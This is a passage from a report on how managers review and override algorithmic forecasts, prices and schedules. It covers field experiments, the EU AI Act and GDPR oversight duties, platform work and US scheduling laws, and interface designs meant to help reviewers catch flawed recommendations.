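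A larger experiment blocked all overrides for 13 days on a random share of 650,000 products in eight countries. Where managers had wanted a bigger discount, blocking it cut revenue by 38% but had no significant average effect on profit. Blocking the half of the overrides with the better predictions reduced profit, while blocking the rest seemed to increase it, although the increase could be due to chance.

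Two weeks is a short time to judge a discount. Zalando's managers sometimes cut prices because they expect to have too much stock left. A coat that does not sell at €50 this week may have to be sold for €15 at the end of the season, and a two-week trial would end before that loss appeared.

### The studies compared

| Study | What managers changed | Override rate | Effect of the overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
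| Kesavan and Kushwaha, randomised trial | Removal of car parts from stores | Over 50% | Profitability down 5.77% overall, but up more than 23% for new products |
| Kesavan and colleagues, field experiment | Sales forecasts for spare parts | About 80% of established products | Profitability up 4.92% |
| Choi and colleagues, company records | Which car parts to stock | 48% | About one in five justified |
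| Khosrowabadi and colleagues, company records | Grocery sales forecasts | 5% | Half improved the forecast |
| Fahse and Schmitt, company records | Bakery sales forecasts | – | Forecast error up |
| Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, company records | Sale prices at Zara | 39% in own stores, 54% in franchises | Not measured directly |
| Huelden and colleagues, randomised trial | Discounts at Zalando expected to do worst | Only products with an override | Profit down |
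| Huelden and colleagues, randomised trial | All discounts at Zalando | About 7% | No significant effect on profit |

The override rates are shares of different things, such as products, prices or recommendations, so they are only roughly comparable, and readers can infer little about results from them. Buyers who changed about 80% of the forecasts made money, while grocery planners who changed 5% made no difference. The accounts of the three car parts studies don't name their retailers, so all three may describe one company, and the table may contain less independent evidence than it seems to.

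### When overrides help

The evidence for overriding is strongest for new products, where both car parts experiments found gains. A refit with old cabling is similar, because none of the earlier jobs in the software's data involved old cabling. Managers also need access to information that the software lacks. AICPA & CIMA report that generalists such as sales managers made better overrides than specialists whose main job was planning stock, apparently because they had more contact with store owners. Length of service and seniority made no difference.

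Human input can also help more when there is more time before the outcome. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, studied forecasts for about 1,888 products that a multinational supplier sold to a Chinese online retailer. People added most to long-range forecasts under low uncertainty, and least to short-range forecasts under high uncertainty. Project budgets are long-range, which is encouraging, but they are also often very uncertain.

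These results on uncertainty conflict with Choi and colleagues' finding that managers' judgement was more useful when demand was volatile. Both may be right, because the studies defined uncertainty and success differently. When demand is volatile, a manager's judgement may help if they can ring a supplier and ask why sales are fluctuating, but not if they are guessing from the same sales figures as the software. Firms therefore have reason to be wary of a rule such as "let people decide when things are uncertain".

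### When overrides do harm

Optimism is the most consistent problem in sales forecasts. The grocery planners made large increases more often than decreases, and those increases were often inaccurate. Fildes and colleagues also found that increases were more likely to make a forecast worse, while decreases, especially large ones, typically improved it. *Light-touch forecasting* (2025) adds that planners are poor at judging how large an increase should be.

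In cost estimates, managers' reductions probably need more scrutiny than their increases, the opposite of the lesson from retailers. Optimism leads a sales planner to raise the forecast, but it leads a project manager to cut the estimated hours. A firm that questioned only increases would fail to check the changes most likely to be overoptimistic.

Managers do harm when they keep applying, out of habit, a rule that the software was meant to replace, as at Zara. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes store managers who regularly delayed orders that the software recommended and rushed to place orders that it did not. Changing the timing of an order can leave a shelf empty or a storeroom full, even though the change may feel minor.

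Small changes are probably a waste of effort. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite Fildes and colleagues (2009) as finding that deviations helped only when they were large. A manager who learns that a street will close has reason to change a forecast a lot, but one who changes it by 3% may only want to feel she contributed. The larger review by Fildes and colleagues found little evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked, and they seemed to react to irrelevant cues instead. *Against Your Better Judgment?* (2007), which surveyed 149 forecasters, listed limiting such adjustments among the basic principles that many organisations ignored.

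### Goals that forecast error and profit can miss

A firm that judges overrides only by forecast accuracy can miss a manager's good reason for making them. Suppose a loaf costs $1 to bake and sells for $4, unsold loaves are worthless, and customers are equally likely to want 80, 100 or 120. The most accurate forecast is 100, which is off by about 13 loaves on average. Baking 100 earns an average of about $273 a day. A baker who raises the number to 120 is off by 20 loaves on average but earns an average of $280, because she loses $3 of profit on each missed sale and only $1 on each unsold loaf.

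The bakery data partly support this objection. Overrides increased the forecast error, so by that measure staff should have accepted the software's forecasts. But the system was designed to reduce overproduction by reducing forecast error, and over time both its forecasts and sales fell. Fahse and Schmitt conclude that the smallest forecast error does not necessarily produce the best business result.

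Sales records may also make low forecasts look more accurate than they are. If 100 people want a loaf and the shop bakes 80, it sells 80, and the forecast of 80 looks perfect. If the baker raises the forecast to 110, the shop sells 100, and the records show an error of ten loaves even though she sold 20 more.

The objection is a good reason not to judge managers by forecast error alone, but it does not show that the bakery's managers did better than the software. Sales may have fallen for other reasons, and the savings from throwing away less bread may have been worth more than the lost sales. Showing whether the overrides were right would require profit and waste figures with and without them.

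This objection is weaker for the experiments that measured profit, because profit already reflects the sales lost when a shelf is empty. But a driver who cannot get a part may also take her future business elsewhere, and the profit on that part would not reflect that loss.

Some goals are not about profit. *When We Know More than AI Can Tell* (Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold, 2025) combines data on almost a million forecasting decisions with interviews at a bakery chain in Central Europe. Staff overruled forecasts partly because of what they could see and sense, and partly for reasons of craft that conflict with economic efficiency. This may be the same company as in the 2023 study, since two of the researchers worked on both, but neither abstract names it. A baker's pride in a full display may deserve some weight, but the chain's owners have to decide how much bread they are willing to waste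 for it.

The parts retailer had a similar conflict over whose goals should count. When managers overrode the software, they reduced the stock 7% of the time for company-owned stores and 37% of the time for independent stores. Choi and colleagues consider this a harmful effect of pressure from the independent owners, who watched their cash closely and saw the software as a sales ploy. An earlier account of the research, *(When) Does Human Intervention in Predictive Analytics Judgments Help Or Hurt?*, attributes this to a form of accountability that led staff to adopt the views of the people evaluating them. The retailer probably lost sales as a result, but an owner who is short of cash may reasonably prefer to stock fewer parts.

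In a project, the goal that the forecast leaves out is often protection against a bad outcome. Suppose the manager adds 80 hours, at $50 an hour, to a sound estimate of 480 to remove a 20% risk of a $30,000 penalty for finishing late. She spends $4,000 to save an average of $6,000. The software's estimate will look more accurate in the records of the four jobs in five where nothing goes wrong.

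## Who answers for an approved AI plan, and what does the law require?

If the electrical work in the office refit takes 640 hours, three electricians will need more than five weeks instead of the planned four. The firm's records will show which manager approved the plan, but may omit that the 480-hour estimate never appeared on her screen, that she had two hours for forty approvals, or that she needed her director's consent for a fourth electrician.

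Each of these facts weakens the case for blaming her, because she needed time, information and authority together. Two hours for forty plans gave her three minutes for each. More time would not have helped if she could not see the estimate, and seeing it would not have helped if she could not add an electrician. Hard enforcement, which Amazon's documents set as a goal for its warehouses, removes the manager's authority but can leave the manager responsible for the result.

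### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that a person can take the blame when a system she barely controlled goes wrong, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Elish names this role after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light showed whether the system had sent a valve the signal to close, not whether the valve had closed. The valve stuck open, and the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing cooling water. Elish argues that accounts of the accident put too much of the blame on the operators and too little on the design. Planning software can mislead managers in a similar way. A manager may take a green tick beside a schedule to mean that the plan will work, when the tick may mean only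 that the schedule satisfies the constraints someone entered.

Elish drew on a handful of accidents, which show how the wrong person can be blamed but not how often this happens. Some managers do deserve blame. If the refit manager had seen the old cabling, had time to think and could have added an electrician, the software's advice would be a poor excuse.

### Does human review make bad software look safe?

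In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examines 41 such policies and raises two objections. First, people often cannot do the job these policies give them, partly because of automation bias. Second, a promise of human review can legitimise a flawed system. An agency may adopt software it would never trust alone because an official will check each decision. When the software fails, the agency and the vendor can both blame the official.

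A private firm can likewise buy staffing software on the grounds that a manager approves every plan, and never find out how many bad plans managers catch. Green would require agencies to show in advance that the software suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight, and then to submit both claims to public review.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, share many of these doubts but point out that people in an automated process do more than correct errors. They can also give reasons, keep things running when the system breaks down, and treat the people affected with respect. A nurse who has lost a day off can take her case to the ward manager, and that has some value even if the manager is no better at rostering than the software. But this does not answer Green's second objection, because a sympathetic hearing does not fix a flawed roster.

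A more practical defence of human review is that reviewers sometimes have private information, as the car parts buyers seem to have had about new products. *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Laux, 2023) accepts that overseers will sometimes fail and proposes checks on them too. Both replies justify keeping human review where it works, but neither is a reason for a firm to assume that it works, which is the assumption Green attacks.

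### What the EU AI Act asks of the software and the firm

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its main oversight duties to systems it classes as high-risk. Some duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and others on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Article 14 mainly concerns design. The provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, and must enable them to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples in the table are invented.

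| What the overseer must be able to do | Example for a ward manager approving a roster |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for faults | She knows that it has no record of training days |
| Stay aware of automation bias | She knows that a year of good rosters may make her less careful |
| Interpret the output correctly | She can tell a legal limit from a penalty setting |
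| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can change a shift |
| Intervene or stop the system | She can halt tonight's automatic redraft |

Article 14 covers understanding and overriding a plan, but it does not expressly require the software to respond to a counter-proposal. A system with clear instructions and an edit box might therefore comply even if the manager could not test an alternative. The Act calls for reviewers to be aware of automation bias but does not require them to succeed in resisting it, and it sets no limit on how many flawed recommendations they may approve.

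Article 26 requires the firm, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The article does not mention time, although a regulator could reasonably argue that three minutes per plan is not enough support. The firm must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant, monitor the system, and tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

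These articles would make hard enforcement difficult for a high-risk roster, because someone must be able to override it. That person does not have to be the shop manager, so a firm could give the power to a regional office and still block every change a shop manager tries to make.

The duties apply to organisations, and a firm that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Act does not fine the manager for approving a bad plan, but it does not stop her employer from disciplining her.

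None of these duties applies yet to systems used in employment. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, kept the wording of Articles 14 and 26 but postponed the rules for high-risk systems. For employment systems, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Under Article 111, most systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, so some rostering systems may stay outside the rules for longer.

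### Three plans tested against Annex III

Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Its entry on work covers recruitment, decisions on promotion and dismissal, and decisions "affecting terms of work-related relationships". It also covers allocating tasks by individual behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring or evaluating workers.

Suppose a construction scheduling tool uses no personal data. It schedules tasks and cranes, and decides that the refit needs three electricians without choosing which three. Because it makes no decision about any individual, it almost certainly falls outside the AI Act's high-risk category for employment. Articles 14 and 26 would not apply unless the tool fell into another high-risk category. A traditional solver may not even count as an AI system, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines on that definition exclude some established optimisation methods.

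Many project plans are of this kind, so the Act's detailed oversight rules will not apply to them. If the software is an AI system, the firm still has a general duty to support its staff's AI literacy. The Omnibus softened this duty, and firms need not guarantee any particular level of literacy under it. Older law can matter more. The EU's 1992 directive on construction sites (92/57/EEC) requires the client or project supervisor to consider safety when planning the stages of work and estimating how long they will take. That duty applies whether a person or a program drew up the schedule.

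**A roster based on availability** is the hardest case. Being free on Saturdays is not obviously a behaviour or a personal trait, so the wording on task allocation may not apply. But a roster can affect the terms of someone's work. If Tom and Priya have no guaranteed hours and earn €15 an hour, and the roster gives Tom 30 hours and Priya 12, he earns €450 and she earns €180. For staff on fixed hours, it is harder to argue that a roster affects their terms if it only decides who opens the shop on Tuesday.

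The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) may put such rosters in the high-risk class. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the draft presumes that shift-scheduling algorithms are high-risk. The firm's summary does not distinguish rosters based only on availability from those that also score workers, and the draft could change.

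A provider might instead rely on Article 6(3), which exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, notes that these exemptions should be read narrowly under the draft. A program that turns a manager's handwritten roster into a calendar might qualify, but one that sets each worker's hours probably would not, so a firm would be prudent to treat the latter as high-risk.

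Annex III clearly covers software that allocates tasks based on workers' behaviour or traits. Examples include sending urgent packages to whoever worked fastest last month, or assigning work by size or age, as in the Amazon manager's reasoning about Henry and Henrietta. The Article 6(3) exemption is not available for systems that profile people, and profiling includes using personal data to evaluate their performance at work.

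A manager's signature does not take such a system out of the high-risk class, because a tool that materially influences an employment decision may be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*). A firm can also move from the second case to the third without buying anything new, by adding speed scores to a roster that was based only on availability.

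### When approval is only a formality

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to rosters with named staff. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include explicit consent and necessity for a contract. When a firm relies on either, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

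Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not normally apply if the manager really reviews the roster. If the roster takes effect by default and she never opens it, the decision is solely automated, whatever her job description says. For cases in between, guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018 require meaningful oversight, rather than a token gesture, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

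The Court of Justice of the EU widened the rule in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, a roster score that managers nearly always follow might also count, but an employer could argue that a ruling about credit doesn't apply to rosters.

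For Article 22 to apply, the decision must also have a serious effect on a person. Moving a worker's shift by an hour is unlikely to qualify, but cutting most of their hours for a month might. The GDPR does not cover a construction schedule that contains no personal data.

### Stronger rights for platform workers

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive deals with oversight of scheduling more directly. It covers automated systems that make or support decisions on working time, pay and access to assignments, but only for people who work through digital platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo, not for supermarket staff rostered by their employer.

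Platforms must have enough people to oversee these systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them. At least every two years, they must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, and must involve workers' representatives. Only a person may decide to suspend or terminate a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation of a decision and, if it is one of the more serious ones, a review. The platform must reply to a review request within two weeks.

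The directive also protects overseers from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. Of the legal provisions, this one most directly addresses Elish's concern, because a reviewer who fears punishment for overriding the software has formal authority but can't freely use it. Article 26 of the AI Act requires "support" for overseers but doesn't explicitly protect them from such treatment.

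Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the 2 December 2026 deadline for writing the directive into national law, according to an EUobserver analysis relayed in 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reported in late November that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft.

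The delay matters because a worker generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law puts it into effect. The European Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to court, which can lead to fines. But a case may take years, and it does not give a driver a human reviewer in the meantime.

### What US state laws cover

California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026, applies from 1 July 2027. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system for a disciplinary or dismissal decision. If an employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer may not use a result that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

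This is a stricter test than asking a reviewer whether anything looks wrong, because a reviewer who finds no evidence either way has to reject the result. A manager who finds nothing wrong with a plan will usually approve it. The employee also gets a written notice and can ask for a description of her own data. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

SB 947's human review rule does not cover scheduling, so an employer can let software set next week's roster without anyone checking it. However, the law does not define a disciplinary decision, and a worker who loses her shifts after a low productivity score could argue that she has been disciplined. SB 947 also bans using automated systems to violate any labour, safety or civil rights law, which would include using software to schedule people in breach of a local rest rule.

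A broader bill, the California Legislature's *SB 7* (2025), expressly counted work schedules and work assignments as employment decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting, HR Dive reports, to "unfocused notification requirements" that would cover even innocuous tools. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* describes the bill as applying to virtually all employment decisions. Its notice rules did, but its human review rule was also limited to discipline, dismissal and the deactivation of workers' accounts. Employers would have had to tell workers about scheduling software, but not to have anyone check the schedules.

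SB 947 leaves separate privacy rules in place. Under these California Privacy Protection Agency regulations, larger businesses will have duties from January 2027 when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in certain decisions, including allocating work. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the output, consider other relevant information and have authority to change the decision. California and Illinois also restrict discriminatory uses of automated systems in employment, which can include how a firm assigns shifts, but those rules target unfair results and do not require a manager to review each roster.

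### How scheduling rules work in practice

The US laws that regulate schedules most directly are the Fair Workweek laws, in force in several cities and one state. They apply whether a person or a program made the schedule. They generally require employers to give workers advance notice of their schedules and a good-faith estimate of their hours, pay extra for late changes, allow a minimum rest between shifts, and offer open shifts to existing staff before hiring anyone new.

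For *Regulating Algorithmic Management* (2025), Lynn, Kim and colleagues interviewed 38 people about these laws in 2022 and 2023: eight regulators, six lawyers for employers, four worker advocates, seven managers and 13 workers. They interviewed no software vendors, so the study's information about vendors comes from people who dealt with them. The study can show how things go wrong but not how often they do.

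Of 38 scheduling products whose websites the researchers examined, 32 advertised help with labour laws and 23 mentioned specific Fair Workweek provisions. But software needs a yes-or-no answer even where the law may leave room for judgement. One lawyer, for example, wondered whether an employer owes extra pay when a worker asks to leave early and still gets paid for the full shift. Some regulators deliberately kept their guidance vague because they feared employers would use precise instructions to find loopholes. Vendors also had little reason to tailor a product to a small city's rules.

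Managers could end up relying on protection that their software did not provide. One believed that the software made shifts comply automatically, but the software could not detect violations. Another's software marked illegally short rests with a small warning triangle, which she sometimes overlooked, and she wanted it to block such shifts outright. That is a reasonable argument for making software enforce legal limits strictly, which is very different from making it enforce a staffing forecast that may be wrong.

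Overrides could also harm the workers whom human oversight should protect. Regulators described managers who chose a false reason for a schedule change to deny the worker extra pay. The AI Act treats overrides mainly as a safeguard, but in these cases the software may have applied the pay rule correctly until a manager intervened.

The screen's design could also favour the employer. One regulator found that a vendor had made giving up extra pay the default, and workers had to decline it before they could see the option to accept the money. In Seattle, an employer who wants an exemption from extra pay must have a one-to-one conversation with the worker as well as get their consent. Regulators there and elsewhere said records often lacked evidence of the required procedures. One regulator described workers who did not remember such a conversation, although the software held a signature beside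 a ticked box.

Enforcement agencies also struggled with the records. Schedules did not match timesheets, some data lacked timestamps, and newer agencies had few people who could analyse the records. One regulator did not know what to do with the good-faith estimates, because the law set no threshold for how far actual hours could differ from them.

Lynn and colleagues conclude that laws focused on technology as a product, such as the AI Act, may not protect workers adequately. This slightly understates the AI Act's scope, because Article 26 also regulates how employers use a system. But an inspector enforcing Article 26 could still struggle to establish whether a manager had properly reviewed a plan. A log may show that a trained manager with full authority approved a roster at 4.03 pm, but the inspector would also need to know how many others she approved just before then to judge whether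 she had time to read it.

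## Which design measures help managers keep control?

A firm that wants its managers to check plans properly can change the software, the interface or the managers' working conditions. Some changes lead managers to follow recommendations more often, while others help them catch the flawed ones. These effects are easy to confuse because both can improve results when the software is usually right.

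In the earlier example of 100 recommendations, the careful manager overrode 16 flawed recommendations and 4 sound ones and made 92 good decisions, while the careless manager overrode 4 flawed and 16 sound ones and made 68. Suppose a new screen halves their overrides but doesn't change how well they choose them. The careful manager now overrides 8 flawed recommendations and 2 sound ones, so her total falls to 86. The careless manager overrides 2 flawed and 8 sound ones, so hers rises to 74. A firm should therefore find out how good its managers' overrides are before it tries to reduce them.

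### Letting managers adjust the output

People often become reluctant to use an algorithm after they see it make mistakes. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) thought people might tolerate the mistakes if they could correct some of them. In a laboratory experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 school students had ranked in a maths test. They could use a statistical model whose predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

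The size of the permitted change hardly mattered. In a second experiment, with 816 online workers, 47% chose the model when they could change nothing, 68% when they could move each prediction by 2 percentiles, and 71% when the limit was 5 or 10.

In a third experiment, people who chose to adjust the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles were off by an average of 17.9 percentiles, compared with about 20 for those who adjusted them freely and 24.5 for those who ignored the model. But people who left the predictions unchanged did about as well as those who made limited adjustments, with an average error of 18.2. The limit helped because it kept people close to the model's predictions, and their corrections added little.

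That finding is a poor guide for a manager who knows something the model does not, because the participants and the model in these experiments had the same nine facts about each student. In the office refit, a 10% limit would let the manager raise the estimate from 480 hours to 528, although the old cabling means the job needs 640. She might feel more in control, but her plan would still be 112 hours short. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that tight limits may not improve accuracy when people know something important that the algorithm does not.

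Later tests support the effect on adoption. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* repeated the experiment and found that people were less averse to an algorithm when they could change its results by even a few percent. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants in a pricing game used an algorithm more when it recommended prices than when they outsourced pricing to it. But they used it less in later rounds, especially when they outsourced pricing, so a firm should not judge adoption by the first few weeks.

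Editing can also damage a good plan, as it did in the experiment with AI agents that carried out everyday tasks. A small edit is harder to define for a schedule than for a percentile, because moving one task by a day can move dozens of others.

### Building the manager's forecast into the software

Managers may be more willing to follow software that uses their own forecasts. Kawaguchi (2019), in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, tested this at a company that runs drinks vending machines around Tokyo. Each week, an algorithm recommended which products to put in each machine, then used the sales figures to update its estimates. In one version, the algorithm's starting estimates for new products included the workers' predictions.

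The algorithm increased revenue in simulations but not in the field, because on average the workers did not follow its advice. They became slightly more willing to follow it when the algorithm used their forecasts, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023). An earlier summary (HKUST, 2022) reports that the best performers had been more likely than others to ignore the advice, but became more likely to follow it once the algorithm used their forecasts.

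The workers said they ignored the advice mainly because it meant more work. Asking for their forecasts does not reduce that work. If a solver keeps moving electricians between sites to save an occasional hour, a manager may reject its plans because each move takes several phone calls. The firm would do better to add a penalty for each move to the solver's objective.

The accounts also differ on when workers followed the advice. Kawaguchi found that they followed it more when sales were volatile, but according to the 2023 summary, they followed it less. Neither account is a sound basis for deciding which managers a firm should ask for forecasts.

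The method suits repeated decisions better than single ones. Suppose the software gives a worker's prediction the same weight as four weeks of sales data. After 12 weeks of sales, the prediction makes up a quarter of the estimate (4 out of 16), so a bad guess matters less as sales data accumulate. In the refit, no such data arrive before the manager decides how many electricians to book. The stronger evidence for using managers' forecasts is the 2025 experiment with car parts buyers, whose changes to the sales forecasts raised profitability.

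### Changing the recommendation in advance

If a firm can predict which recommendations people will reject, it can change those recommendations beforehand. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried this in the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where software tells packers which box to use and how to fill it (*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*). Packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time.

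According to the researchers, packers depart from the instructions either because they have information the algorithm lacks and can find a better solution, or because the instructions are too awkward to follow exactly. The new software predicted which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box and adjusted the instructions for those packages. In a randomised trial, the share of these packages that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and the packages' average packing time fell by 4.5%. Another abstract of the same article, listed under Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022), *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, gives 30.1% and 24.5%, almost the same drop.

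If the software prevents a switch by recommending a larger box from the start, the firm still pays for the extra cardboard, although the trial did save time. According to Olin Blog's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, the researchers believe that AI should always support human judgement, oversight and discretion. But their main results concern how often packers followed instructions and how fast they worked, not whether they could tell good instructions from bad ones.

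In project planning, this approach could save a manager from moving the same inspection off a Friday every week, but the software could also learn her bad habits. Software that learned from Zara's managers, for example, might start recommending the price cuts it was meant to prevent. The firm should therefore find out why managers reject recommendations before training the software to anticipate those rejections. The software should also mark what it changed. Otherwise, the override rate will fall and nobody will see that the manager and the solver disagreed.

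A firm might go further and let an algorithm assign work instead of managers. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested this at Peru's environmental enforcement agency by randomly varying whether managers or an algorithm chose analysts' cases. Replacing managers with the algorithm reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. Separately, adding suggested completion dates to randomly selected cases raised that share by about 4 points.

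Managers were allocating casework to people, which is closer to project staffing than packing boxes is. They may have known which analysts suited which cases. A better algorithm might beat them, but the result is a reason to test whether software improves on managers' assignments before it replaces them.

### Making managers think before they see the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause, that makes people think instead of deciding quickly. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such functions with 199 online workers. For each pictured meal, the workers had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a similar-tasting substitute with less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

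Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when the AI was uncertain. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion. Results did not differ significantly among these three forcing steps, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
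| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing steps made people less likely to follow the AI's mistakes, but people without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. For the complete decision, which also involved choosing a replacement, people followed wrong suggestions 26% of the time with a forcing step and 30% without one, a difference that could be due to chance.

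The forcing steps may also have made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages in the table imply that accuracy on the other questions fell from about 72% to 67%. This is a rough calculation from adjusted averages, but such a drop would explain why the overall score hardly changed despite a large gain on the questions the AI got wrong.

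People also found the software more complex with a forcing step. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more on the complete decision. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose from 2% to 11%, while the others' rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. A 30-second wait before each of forty approvals also adds 20 minutes, and a manager may spend that time reading her email.

More recent experiments show that people who decide first can still be misled by bad advice. In Kahn and colleagues' aircraft experiment, everyone answered before seeing the advice, and some people still switched to the AI's wrong answer. *(De)Noise* (2024) found that people who reviewed their estimates with an algorithm's advice moved most estimates towards the advice and rarely moved any away. Neither result shows how much worse people would have done if they had seen the advice first.

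A manager can write down her own estimates of a few important numbers before she sees the software's, but she cannot do the same for the best order of 300 tasks. If she estimates 640 hours and the software then shows 480, the gap gives her a reason to investigate.

### Following advice or judging it

Of the four main experiments, only the meal experiment measured whether people got better at rejecting bad advice. The table also includes the Peruvian trial.

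| Experiment | Whom it observed | What it measured | Did it test whether people rejected bad advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Laboratory participants and online workers | Use of the model and forecast accuracy | No |
| Kawaguchi | Vending machine workers | Following the advice, and sales | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Warehouse packers | Switching to larger boxes, and packing time | No |
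| Ferreira and Cermeño León | Analysts at an enforcement agency | Cases finished on time | No |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Online workers | Accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong | Yes |

Firms benefit when managers follow good software, but a higher rate of compliance may come from cases where managers should have relied on their own judgement. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* found that store managers departed from the software's orders most when it was most precise, and were more likely to comply when it was least precise and their own judgement was most valuable. The study calls this a "compliance trap". A campaign to raise compliance everywhere would help when the software is precise but could make decisions worse when it is not.

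Forcing managers to use an algorithm makes it impossible to learn whether they judge well. *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption* (Cao et al.) describes an experiment in which some workers could only let an algorithm book a teacher for a potential customer, while others could only book one themselves. Forced use may help people get used to an algorithm, but it also prevents them from rejecting a bad recommendation.

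Better software can also weaken judgement. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* sets out a model in which people have less reason to pay attention as an AI improves, so a better AI can produce worse results overall. Suppose one system is right 95% of the time and its reviewer has stopped looking, so 95% of decisions are right. Another is right 85% of the time, but its reviewer corrects 80% of the mistakes and never rejects a sound recommendation, so 97% of decisions are right (85% + 0.8 × 15%). A firm that upgrades its software should therefore check whether its managers still catch errors.

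### Measures with less direct evidence

The evidence for the following measures comes from studies of other tasks, surveys or reasoning about how the measures work, rather than from trials with managers approving project plans.

What-if tools, such as those in the San Francisco school study and on Haid and colleagues' website, let a manager challenge a plan rather than only accept or reject it. Neither study measured whether the tools helped people catch more errors. A manager could also keep changing the inputs until she gets the plan she already wanted. A record of the inputs she tried would make this easier to spot.

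Showing the objective and the main assumptions takes little effort. If the screen shows that the solver minimised the finish date and assumed 480 hours of electrical work, the manager can see that it did not account for a contract penalty or the old cabling. This fits the evidence that explanations help when people can check them. But a list of 300 assumptions would make the important one hard to find, so the software should first list the assumptions that would change the plan if they were slightly wrong.

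A range of finish dates reflects uncertainty better than a single date, but many of the nurses and ward managers in the study by Rollwagen and colleagues misread the bands that showed uncertainty. A sentence stating the consequences may work better. If the wiring needs all 480 hours that three electricians can work in four weeks, the software could display, "Any overrun on the wiring will make the job late unless you add someone." Nobody appears to have tested such wording with project managers.

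Showing a manager several alternative plans could help her see what she gives up by choosing one. For the four-task project, the software might show the plan that finishes on day 8 beside the one that completes task D by day 5. This follows from Fok and Weld's untested prediction about comparing paths through a maze. The alternatives have to differ in ways that matter, because three rosters that only swap two identical electricians would triple her reading without helping her choose. A mediocre plan could also look good beside two poor alternatives.

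A firm can ask managers who override a recommendation to choose a reason code from a short list, which might include wrong data, a missing fact, disagreement with the objective and personal preference. The answers would help the firm correct Priya's availability once instead of changing her shifts every week. But the extra work may lead managers to approve more flawed plans, as it did in the emissions experiment, and some may give false reasons, as some did under the Fair Workweek laws. To reduce the number of flawed plans approved, the firm could also ask for a reason for a random sample of approvals, so that approving is not always easier.

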